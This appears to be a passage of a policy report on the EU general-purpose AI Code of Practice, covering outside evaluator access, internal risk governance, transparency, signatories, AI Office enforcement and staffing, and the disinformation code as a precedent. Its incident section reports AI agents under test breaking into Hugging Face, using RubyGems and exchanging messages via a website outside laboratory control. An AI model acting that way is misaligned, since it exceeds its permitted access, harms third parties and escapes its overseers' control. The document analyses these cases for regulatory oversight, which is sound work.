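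Evaluators who work before release depend more on their contracts. Providers must include these evaluators' available reports in the Model Report and let the evaluators control publication, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A strict non-disclosure agreement could therefore keep an evaluator's own report from the public and perhaps from the AI Office. The Office would still receive the relevant test results, because the provider must report those itself.

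### How much access is adequate

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get too little access to judge a model reliably. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, well short of the Code's 20 business days. The main danger is a false negative, in which a dangerous ability goes undetected.

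They propose three levels of access and match them to the Code's glossary, where "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the glossary | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
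| AL2 | Grey-box: also some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | State of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to internals, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

The levels would give companies and evaluators a common vocabulary, which the Code lacks. Their match with the glossary is less certain. Under the Code, evaluators get "adequate" access, a word the glossary doesn't define, and "as appropriate" applies only to some of the details, such as access to the model's internals. AL1 also looks too low for a full assessment before release, because the Code requires those evaluations to be at least state of the art. Many of the minor updates for which AL1 might suffice would need no outside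 evaluation, since they would count as similarly safe.

An evaluator with deeper access could leak secrets, work out a model's design from its output probabilities, or misuse a version without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and controlled interfaces that don't expose the parameters. This is plausible for AL2, but some of the tools for AL3 are immature. Secure enclaves, which let outsiders examine a model without seeing its secrets, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

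The Commission can get more access to a model than any evaluator the provider invites. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the model's parameters, its source code and every level of access that employees have. The Commission may also order the provider to switch off logging so that the provider can't watch the tests. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

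The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) criticised the draft for looking back only 12 months at an expert's contracts with providers, when the European Medicines Agency bars people who were employed in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The final text refers to "at least" 12 months and adds a compulsory declaration of interests, which Uuk had also requested. A strict three-year ban would be difficult in such a small field, and Uuk accepted that people coming directly from AI companies should be eligible until August 2028.

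### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 concerns the people who manage risk within the company. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities and describes an arrangement for each. A company that adopts all four arrangements, "as appropriate" for its risks, is presumed to fulfil the Measure.

| Responsibility | Arrangement that earns the presumption |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, oversees risk management |
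| Ownership | Executives who run risky activities, such as the head of research, also manage the resulting risks |
| Support and monitoring | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and checks that work without running research or product development |
| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit reports to the supervisory board on whether the system is adequate |

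Small and medium-sized companies may use simpler arrangements, such as one board member instead of a committee. The presumption that a signatory follows one Measure of the Code doesn't establish that the company complies with the Act, so it is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

Separating the second and third roles matters most, because if the executive who wants to release a model also supervises its risk assessment, nobody senior has a clear reason to object. The arrangement is fairly conventional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses companies on similar criteria, including whether they have a risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee.

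Applying it to an AI developer is harder. A head of safety research may test models for danger and also develop training methods that make them more useful, so it is unclear whether that person could hold the monitoring role. On 28 October 2026, the EU's Publications Office released a European Commission study of such questions, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It analyses how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should prioritise, and concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification.

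The study interprets the Measures in the usual legal way, by the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. It also applies the EU principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has practical effect). It then compares the Measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and uses the results to set priorities for each Measure, with a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The checklist should help companies, but it came almost three months after the Commission gained the power to fine them, and a study probably carries less weight than formal guidance from the AI Office.

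The other two Measures are looser. Measure 8.2 requires providers to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture". The Code suggests, as one sign of such a culture, that the provider does not retaliate against workers who report risks to the authorities, but providers firmly commit not to retaliate against outside evaluators who assess models after release. EU whistleblower law protects workers separately, though the chairs warned when they published the Code that this protection had limitations.

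### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text | Summary, if necessary |
| Model Report | Full text, apart from national security redactions | Summary, if necessary |
| Evaluation results | All those relevant to the risks | High-level description within the summary |
| Random samples and six-month plans | Included in the Model Report | No duty to publish |
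| Incident reports | Yes | No duty to publish |
| Records of key decisions | On request | No duty to publish |

Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a Model Report summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer. A company could argue that publication would reduce no risk because the AI Office already has the full report.

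Several MEPs, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, objected to the final text on similar grounds. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that they accused the Commission of allowing provisions on public transparency to be removed at the last minute. Parliament had no chance to comment on the removals.

There are good reasons to keep much of a Model Report secret. It describes what the model can do without safeguards and where the safeguards fail, which would help an attacker. Competitors would like to read the six-month plans. Companies may also be franker with a regulator that has a legal duty of confidentiality.

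But secrecy also protects the AI Office from scrutiny. If the office accepts a weak justification, hardly anyone outside the company will know. Uuk similarly argues that unless the Commission publishes the results of its own evaluations, civil society, the media and the European Parliament cannot properly oversee its enforcement. Uuk recommended that the Commission publish redacted summaries and let outsiders submit evidence during proceedings.

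Companies could publish much more at little risk. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that Halden's threshold is 50 challenges, that its margin is 11 points or that outside testers had four weeks with a version without safeguards. Independent researchers could use those figures to notice that a competitor had set its threshold at 60 or given its testers three days. Since Measure 10.2 already lets companies remove sensitive details, the condition that publication be "necessary" is hard to justify.

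## Who signed, who refused and how the AI Office supervises

Little of what providers report to the AI Office is public, so outsiders judge adherence mainly from the list of signatories, official statements and press reports. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. On 11 October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) still listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories.

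Most of the 21 probably have no model with systemic risk. For them, signing means filling in a documentation form and adopting a copyright policy, and the safety chapter matters only if they build a much larger model. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how well the Code covers dangerous models.

### xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers

xAI accepted the most demanding chapter and refused the two lighter ones. In July 2025 it announced that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. It must now show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The choice is less odd than it looks. The safety chapter lets a company set its own risk thresholds, while the Copyright chapter contains fairly concrete promises, such as obeying robots.txt.

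Meta did not sign any part of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Other companies had made the same complaint about scope during the drafting, and it has some basis. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because as a non-signatory Meta has to persuade the Commission that its own measures are adequate.

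No Chinese developer has signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, although the Act applies to them if they offer their models in the EU. Arab48 points out that publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt a provider from the duties on systemic risk. Open publication does make those duties harder to enforce, because the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

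### How many providers with systemic-risk models have signed

The chairs estimated in 2025 that they were writing the safety chapter for 5 to 15 providers. There is no official public count, so any estimate depends on guesses about which companies have crossed the compute threshold and sell in Europe. These eleven are plausible candidates:

| Developer | Safety and Security chapter | Transparency and Copyright chapters |
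|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Not signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Not signed | Not signed |

Seven of the eleven developers on this list, or about two thirds, have signed the safety chapter. The share would fall to half if the list included three more Chinese developers, and rise to seven of nine if it included only one in total. Outside China, Meta is the only developer that has clearly refused. This is good coverage for a voluntary text, especially since it includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Meta and the Chinese companies, which have not signed, have been the main publishers of large downloadable models, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove.

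### The Taskforce and the collaborative first year

Signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. Its rules of procedure and list of members are in a published Vademecum, and it had met four times by July 2026. The Taskforce lets the Office explain what it expects before a dispute arises, which is useful because so much of the Code depends on words like "appropriate". The drawback, as with the drafting, is that the regulator and the regulated companies discuss what the rules mean among themselves, and everyone else relies on short accounts of the meetings.

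The Office also held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with individual companies. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it spent the year to August 2026 holding these dialogues, supporting implementation and receiving information from providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the approach as very cooperative. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the Office, so he saw it first-hand, though from the companies' side.

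Cooperation varied even among signatories. In June 2026, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* contrasted OpenAI's offer of access with Anthropic, which was under pressure to open its Mythos model to EU institutions. Anthropic had just declined to discuss the model's cyber risks with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It did offer ENISA access to the model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

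The US government was also an obstacle. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that it took the EU months to test Mythos following US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. The Commission can now demand access to a model, but that power may be of little use if the US government forbids the company to grant access.

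### The powers since 2 August 2026

| Power | What the Commission can do | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | Demand documents and explanations | More than 30 companies since August 2026 |
| Model evaluations (Article 92) | Test a model itself or through appointed experts | No formal evaluation announced |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Ask a provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
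| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The transition period for models from before August 2025 generally runs until August 2027, so whether the Commission has a case can depend on the model's age.

The Commission does not want to depend on what companies tell it. It is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also opened reporting channels, described in its own *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). People who work with a provider can use a whistleblower tool, and downstream companies have their own channel for complaints about models. The tool for the general public covers only AI systems that the Office supervises, so a novelist with a complaint about a model's training data apparently has no dedicated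 channel.

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists among the members four of the thirteen people who led the drafting of the Code: Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. They know the text better than almost anyone, but they are less detached judges of whether it works than experts who did not draft it.

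### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports that date, since it reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, which is too late. That is probably the date of Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests, since Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) notes that she wrote it that weekend.

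One of the two sets of questions was about safety. It covered how companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or by an AI, and secure the physical infrastructure. It also covered how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Commitment 6, Appendix 3.5 and Measure 3.5 of the Code deal with these subjects, so a signatory that had done the work they require should have had most of the answers ready.

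The copyright set went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv also reports that many other providers had published summaries with little detail.

The Commission has not named the recipients. Virkkunen said that they included developers of the most advanced models but not every provider, because the Office had already been in close dialogue with some. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. Euractiv and Mondaq write that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone, while a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave the same figure for both subjects together, which is the safer account. Either way, only 22 companies had signed any part of the Code, so at least nine recipients had signed none of it.

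Each letter bore the title "Simple request for information", and Regnier also played them down. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes him as saying that dialogue with all the companies was continuing. The sources disagree about what happens to a company that ignores such a letter. Mondaq warns of fines of up to 3% of turnover for ignoring any request under Article 91. Euractiv says the company would receive a second request and be fined only if it failed to answer that one. The practical difference is small, since ignoring the first letter would gain a company little more than a few weeks and would make the regulator suspicious.

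By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Regnier cited the information companies had handed over as evidence that the rules worked, but declined to give details. In mid-October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had so far only asked for information and had not found a breach or imposed a sanction. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still reported questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but no proceedings against them.

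### When models entered other companies' systems

Those questions concern a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI models under test reached real systems outside the laboratory. All three companies involved had signed the Code.

| Incident | Provider | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used RubyGems, a public software registry, in May | OpenAI | No formal report by 18 September |
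| Agents used a German-language website to exchange messages | OpenAI | No formal report |
| An agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July | OpenAI | A report |
| Models entered the systems of three organisations, disclosed on 30 July | Anthropic | Notice before publication |
| A model entered the systems of three companies, disclosed on 18 September | Google | Not publicly known |

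The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about the July incidents before the public knew. But after independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems incident in September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI maintains that its agents did harmless tasks on RubyGems and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

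Whether OpenAI broke a rule depends on how serious the incident was. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Act required a report. Euractiv notes more cautiously that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be. The Code lists harms that count, such as a serious cybersecurity breach, but leaves the company to interpret "serious". OpenAI seems to have interpreted it narrowly, reporting only the worst of its known incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

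The Commission has pursued the matter under the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary of that report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch, because Regnier refused in early September to say whether the two companies were on the list.

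The models were still being tested, so it is disputed whether the Act applies to them. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the experts Hardwareluxx cites think it does not apply. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, similarly complain of a gap that leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission answers that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider's loss of control affects the EU market.

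The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a model that breaks into a European company does the same damage whether or not it is on sale. The critics' reading fits the literal wording better, because the Act works like product legislation and most of its terms assume a product on the market. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and a case would have to reach it first.

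Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic have followed their commitments under the Code. This is promising because the Code is clearer than the Act on these points. Signatories have agreed to assess and mitigate risks during development, reassess them after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The AI Office could ask for the records and compare them with what the companies did. However, the Commission can fine companies only for breaching the Act. If the Act does not cover models in testing, a signatory could break its commitments on testing without being fined.

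### Other evidence of adherence

On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. Such an account helps readers check which policies a company thinks satisfy which Commitment. It is weak evidence that the policies work, since OpenAI wrote it about itself in the same month that its agent broke into Hugging Face.

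Independent assessments are less favorable, but they don't measure exactly what the Code requires. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and nearly all the policies lacked a quantitative limit on acceptable risk. The Code doesn't require such a limit, so a company could score poorly and still comply with it.

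The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded eight developers in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, while xAI and Meta both got about a D, even though xAI had signed the safety chapter and Meta had not. Two companies are too few to show that signing makes little difference, especially as signatories then still had eight months to finish implementing the Code. But the comparison suggests that the order of the grades reflects how much the companies cared about safety before the Code.

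The Model Reports would be better evidence, but the AI Office has published no comparison of them. If it published only how many reports arrived on time and how many it sent back with questions, outsiders would still learn more than they can from the current list of signatures.

### Staff

The chairs of the safety chapter asked for about 100 people working on AI safety at the Office and about 200 in total. The published figures for 2026 vary a little:

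| Date | Total staff | Safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| June, Virkkunen's reply to a parliamentary question | More than 140 | More than 40 |
| July, Commission official | 145 | 38 |
| October, AFP | About 125 | Not given |
| Chairs' request | About 200 | About 100 |

The Office thus has roughly two thirds of the total staff and two fifths of the safety staff that the chairs wanted. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety unit, it would have only about 76 people.

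Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which suits the incidents of 2026 better than biological risk. Around 40 specialists could be workable for supervising perhaps ten providers. But one Model Report can involve weeks of testing and hundreds of pages, several may arrive in the same month, and the same people would also have to run evaluations and defend decisions in court.

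### Firm enforcement or dialogue

Researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders before August 2026, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* similarly argued in May that the Office's early choices would determine whether providers treated the Code as a serious framework or a gesture.

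A company that fills in its Model Reports carefully does work that a careless competitor avoids, and it will not keep doing so for long if the regulator treats both alike. Touzet would concentrate the AI Office's few enforcement staff on the developers of the most capable models. She would start with cyber risks, but would not neglect biological risks and loss of control just because there has been no visible warning of them yet.

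A Commission official told Soares that the Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The main argument for this approach is that the Office learns about most problems from the companies themselves, and OpenAI might have been slower to mention Hugging Face if it had expected to be fined for its candour. Methods for testing models are also immature, so an official who punishes a company for choosing the wrong safety margin may turn out to be mistaken. And if the Court of Justice annulled the Office's first fine, that would harm the Office's authority more than imposing the fine a year later.

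Political reasons for patience are harder to defend, because they have no bearing on whether a model is safe. Donald Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act. The Commission may well prefer to avoid another such dispute.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because some of the providers' duties are much clearer than others. Dialogue suits questions such as how large a safety margin should be, where nobody knows the answer and the Office needs the companies' data. It is a poor response to a provider that has had over a year to publish a summary of its training data and has not done so. That rule is clear and anyone can see the breach, so the Office could enforce it with little legal risk and show that deadlines matter. The August requests on copyright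 were a first step towards such enforcement. Soares quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who also calls the requests necessary but insufficient.

### Reviewing the Code and withdrawing from it

The AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so a review is due by July 2027. It may propose an update earlier if the technology or the risks change, or if experience with the Act calls for one, and it may design a streamlined procedure for such updates. It can also issue guidance on interpreting the existing text, which is quicker and requires no signatures.

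The 2026 incidents meet all those conditions. Guidance could clarify which incidents count as serious and whether a near miss in a test environment counts as one. Pandit mentions a possible requirement that providers keep models under test off the internet until they have fixed known problems. Adding this requirement would probably need a change to the text.

To join the Code, a provider sends the European Commission a form signed by someone authorized to bind the company, such as a senior executive. An update binds only the signatories that sign the new version, so a company that dislikes a stricter rule can decline it or withdraw from the Code. The Commission's published answers on signing do not mention a notice period for leaving or a duty to give reasons.

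A company that withdrew would be in the same position as one that never signed, and would still be responsible for earlier breaches of the Act. That may be a small burden for a large developer, since its lawyers already have the documents they would need. The reviewers in 2027 will therefore face the same pressure as the original drafters. If they tighten the safety chapter too much for OpenAI or Google, that company could withdraw, and its public departure would embarrass the Commission more than Meta's refusal to join.

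## The disinformation code as precedent

Large platforms have already left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, or dropped parts of it, as its legal weight grew. Platforms and advertisers wrote the code for themselves in 2018, and since July 2025 it has been part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Outsiders have reviewed it repeatedly over eight years, so there is much more evidence on how companies treat it than on how they treat the AI Code.

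### The 2018 code

The Commission called for the disinformation code in April 2018 and convened a forum to produce it. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), the major platforms and advertising-sector associations drafted it. Representatives of the media, academia and civil society sat on a separate "sounding board", which gave advice and published an opinion. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several trade associations signed in October 2018. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020.

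The disinformation code had 15 commitments in five areas: advertising revenue for disinformation sites, political advertising, fake accounts, tools for users, and data for researchers. Each signatory chose the commitments it considered relevant to its services and decided how to carry them out. Although the Commission had asked for the code, it was much closer to self-regulation than the AI Code is. Much disinformation is lawful, and no EU law at the time required platforms to act against lawful disinformation.

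The only sanction for breaking a commitment was expulsion, which depended on companies being willing to expel one another. The signatories also promised to choose an independent organisation to review their annual reports but never managed to engage one, which the Commission recorded as a breach of the code.

### What the 2020 reviews found

The Commission reviewed the code's first year using the signatories' reports, the Commission's own report on the 2019 European elections, and two outside assessments. One came from ERGA, the group of national media regulators. Regulators from 13 member states monitored political advertising before the elections, and 13 took part in a second round of monitoring, which covered the tools for users and researchers. The consultancy VVA wrote the other assessment, based largely on interviews and surveys of signatories, other platforms, regulators, academics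 and civil society.

The reviewers found some progress. For the first time in the EU, platforms labelled political advertisements and put them in searchable public libraries. Outsiders could now learn, for example, that Facebook had carried about 444,000 political advertisements worth €31.5 million between March and September 2019. Other figures were less useful because they were global. Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, but regulators could not tell what that meant for the EU, let alone for one country.

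The Commission called the lack of data and meaningful performance indicators a "fundamental shortcoming". Signatories had argued that a loose approach was necessary because their business models differed. The Commission wanted two kinds of indicator:

- service-level indicators, which measure the results of one platform's policies, such as how many users engage with a fact-check;
- structural indicators, which measure how common disinformation is overall and whether the code has affected it.

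For the second kind, VVA proposed recruiting a representative sample of people in each member state and monitoring, with their consent, which news sources they used. Researchers could then see whether people engaged more or less with the 100 most prominent disinformation sites.

The code's terms were also vague. Signatories had promised to define "issue-based advertising" (advertisements on subjects such as health or the economy), but only Facebook did. ERGA, quoted in Statewatch's *Assessment of the implementation of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, found the measures "too general in terms of content and structure". It also noted that signatories bore costs that other platforms avoided, and that malicious users might move to those platforms. TikTok had become a channel for pandemic conspiracy theories before it signed.

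ERGA and VVA both recommended a co-regulatory backstop with enforcement powers. The national regulators in ERGA had an interest in that conclusion, since they might have gained some of those powers. But the main facts behind it, such as the lack of outside review, were not in dispute.

### The 2022 code

The Commission issued guidance on a stricter text in May 2021, and the signatories rewrote the code with new members. Fact-checkers, researchers and campaign groups, who had only advised in 2018, could now sign it. *The Code*, a page on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's official website, reports 34 signatories in June 2022 and 42 in February 2025. Organisations are still joining. *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (Torrente, 2026) announced in October that a French climate-information group had signed at the Commission's invitation.

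The new text contained 128 measures, with two kinds of reporting requirement. Signatories describe their policies in words and supply numbers through service-level indicators, in some cases for each member state. The largest platforms report every six months and other signatories once a year, and anyone can read the reports in an online Transparency Centre. One indicator covers how many researchers applied for data and how many a platform accepted. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* notes that no other source provided those figures. (The organisation is itself a signatory.)

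The Commission chairs a permanent Task-force made up of the signatories, media regulators, the EU's diplomatic service and the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers.

Companies could still choose which measures to sign, but they had to explain why any measure they declined was not relevant to their service. They could also drop a measure later after discussing it with the Task-force, which had no veto.

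### What recognition under the Digital Services Act changed

The DSA places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and public debate, and take measures to reduce them. Article 45 provides for voluntary codes of conduct, and its second paragraph allows a code to address a particular systemic risk, as Hermanns (2025) explains in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*.

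The signatories asked for this status. In February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, found that the code met the conditions. Recognition took effect on 1 July 2025, when the Code of Practice became a Code of Conduct. The commitments stayed the same, but their legal consequences changed in three ways.

Article 35(1)(h) lists codes of conduct among the ways to reduce systemic risk. The European Commission says that full adherence to the disinformation code "may be considered" an appropriate measure, and it uses the code as a benchmark for compliance, but adherence doesn't create a presumption of conformity. When the Commission recognised a similar code on hate speech a few weeks earlier, it stated that taking part "does not in itself presume compliance", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially integrates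 Code of Conduct on countering hate speech*. Signatories of the AI Code are in much the same position in this respect.

Under Article 37(1)(b), independent auditors check every year whether a very large platform has kept the commitments it signed. Democracy Reporting International explains that after a negative finding, the platform has one month to address the auditor's recommendations and report to the Commission. One weakness of the audit is that each platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. According to the code's preamble, these are expected to differ between companies, so two platforms may pass their audits against quite different standards.

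Democracy Reporting International reads recital 104 of the DSA as making it a potential breach for a platform to refuse to take part in the code without a valid explanation. That is probably too strong, because recitals do not create duties. The Commission can more plausibly cite an unexplained refusal as evidence that a platform has done too little about a risk. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* quotes a fact-checkers' representative as saying that a platform outside the code must still show that it takes equivalent measures.

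The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) now describes the code as part of the DSA's "co-regulatory framework". The companies had agreed most of the code's details before the law existed, which reverses the order set out in the 2003 agreement on better law-making.

### X's exit and the cuts of January 2025

Twitter signed the 2022 code and left it in May 2023, shortly before it became X and about three months before the DSA's duties began to apply to the largest platforms. The Commission had already criticised Twitter's first report as "short of data", according to The Verge Today. Leaving ended X's reporting under the code but not its duties under the DSA. When the Commission announced the code's recognition in February 2025, Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* described X as the notable exception among the major platforms.

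The other companies stayed but promised less. In January 2025, they submitted new lists of the measures they accepted as part of the request for recognition. Democracy Reporting International compared these with the 2022 lists for eleven services. Each list could contain up to 132 items.

| Service | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
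| Bing | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
| Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |

The total number of measures companies signed up to fell by 31%, from 845 to 581. This understates the retreat, because many of the measures concern running the code, such as attending the Task-force or maintaining the Transparency Centre, and companies mostly kept those. Without them, the average per service fell by 44%, from about 45 to 25. Commitments on fact-checking fell most, from an average of 6.6 of the 12 measures to 2.4.

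Some of the cuts had a reasonable explanation. Google, Microsoft and TikTok no longer allowed political advertising, so they saw no need for commitments on labelling it. Democracy Reporting International replies that a company still has to enforce its ban, and that political actors got around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections. All the platforms also dropped a commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers who wanted data.

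The case for dropping fact-checking was weaker. LinkedIn called those measures disproportionate to its risks, although its own 2024 risk assessment had rated election misinformation as high risk. Google said its existing tools were enough but did not name them in its list. Meta kept most of its fact-checking commitments but reserved the right to reconsider, and TikTok kept some on the condition that similar services did the same.

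LinkedIn withdrew from several commitments on helping users, citing "auditing challenges" and arguing that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too vague. In early 2025 *The AI Act's GPAI Code* had warned that if regulators enforce voluntary promises like legal duties, companies lose their incentive to promise more than the minimum. The timing of the cuts fits that warning, but they coincided with a change of government in Washington and Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States, so the audit duty alone can't explain them.

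The Commission endorsed the code anyway. In the press release reproduced in CDE Almería's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation*, it encouraged platforms to discuss their commitments in key areas with the Task-force and to fill the gaps in their data. It might have persuaded them to restore some measures by withholding its approval until they did, but if the conversion had failed, even the remaining measures would have gone without an audit.

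The Task-force does not seem to have been much of a restraint since then. In June 2025 Google announced the end of a feature that displayed fact-checks in search results. By Google's own figures, users in the EU had seen these fact-checks over 120 million times every six months. *Report September 2025* (2025), published on the disinformation code's website, says that Google apparently did not inform the Task-force.

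### Evidence on compliance

The most systematic evaluation covers the period before recognition. Botan and Meyer (2025), in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, led EDMO's review of eight commitments on media literacy, research and fact-checking. They looked at seven services of Meta, Microsoft, Google and TikTok from January to June 2024. Two reviewers read each service's report, scored it on a common grid and checked its claims against outside sources where they could. Of the 32 overall ratings, only four were high:

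| Company | High | Partial | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Google | 2 | 4 | 2 |
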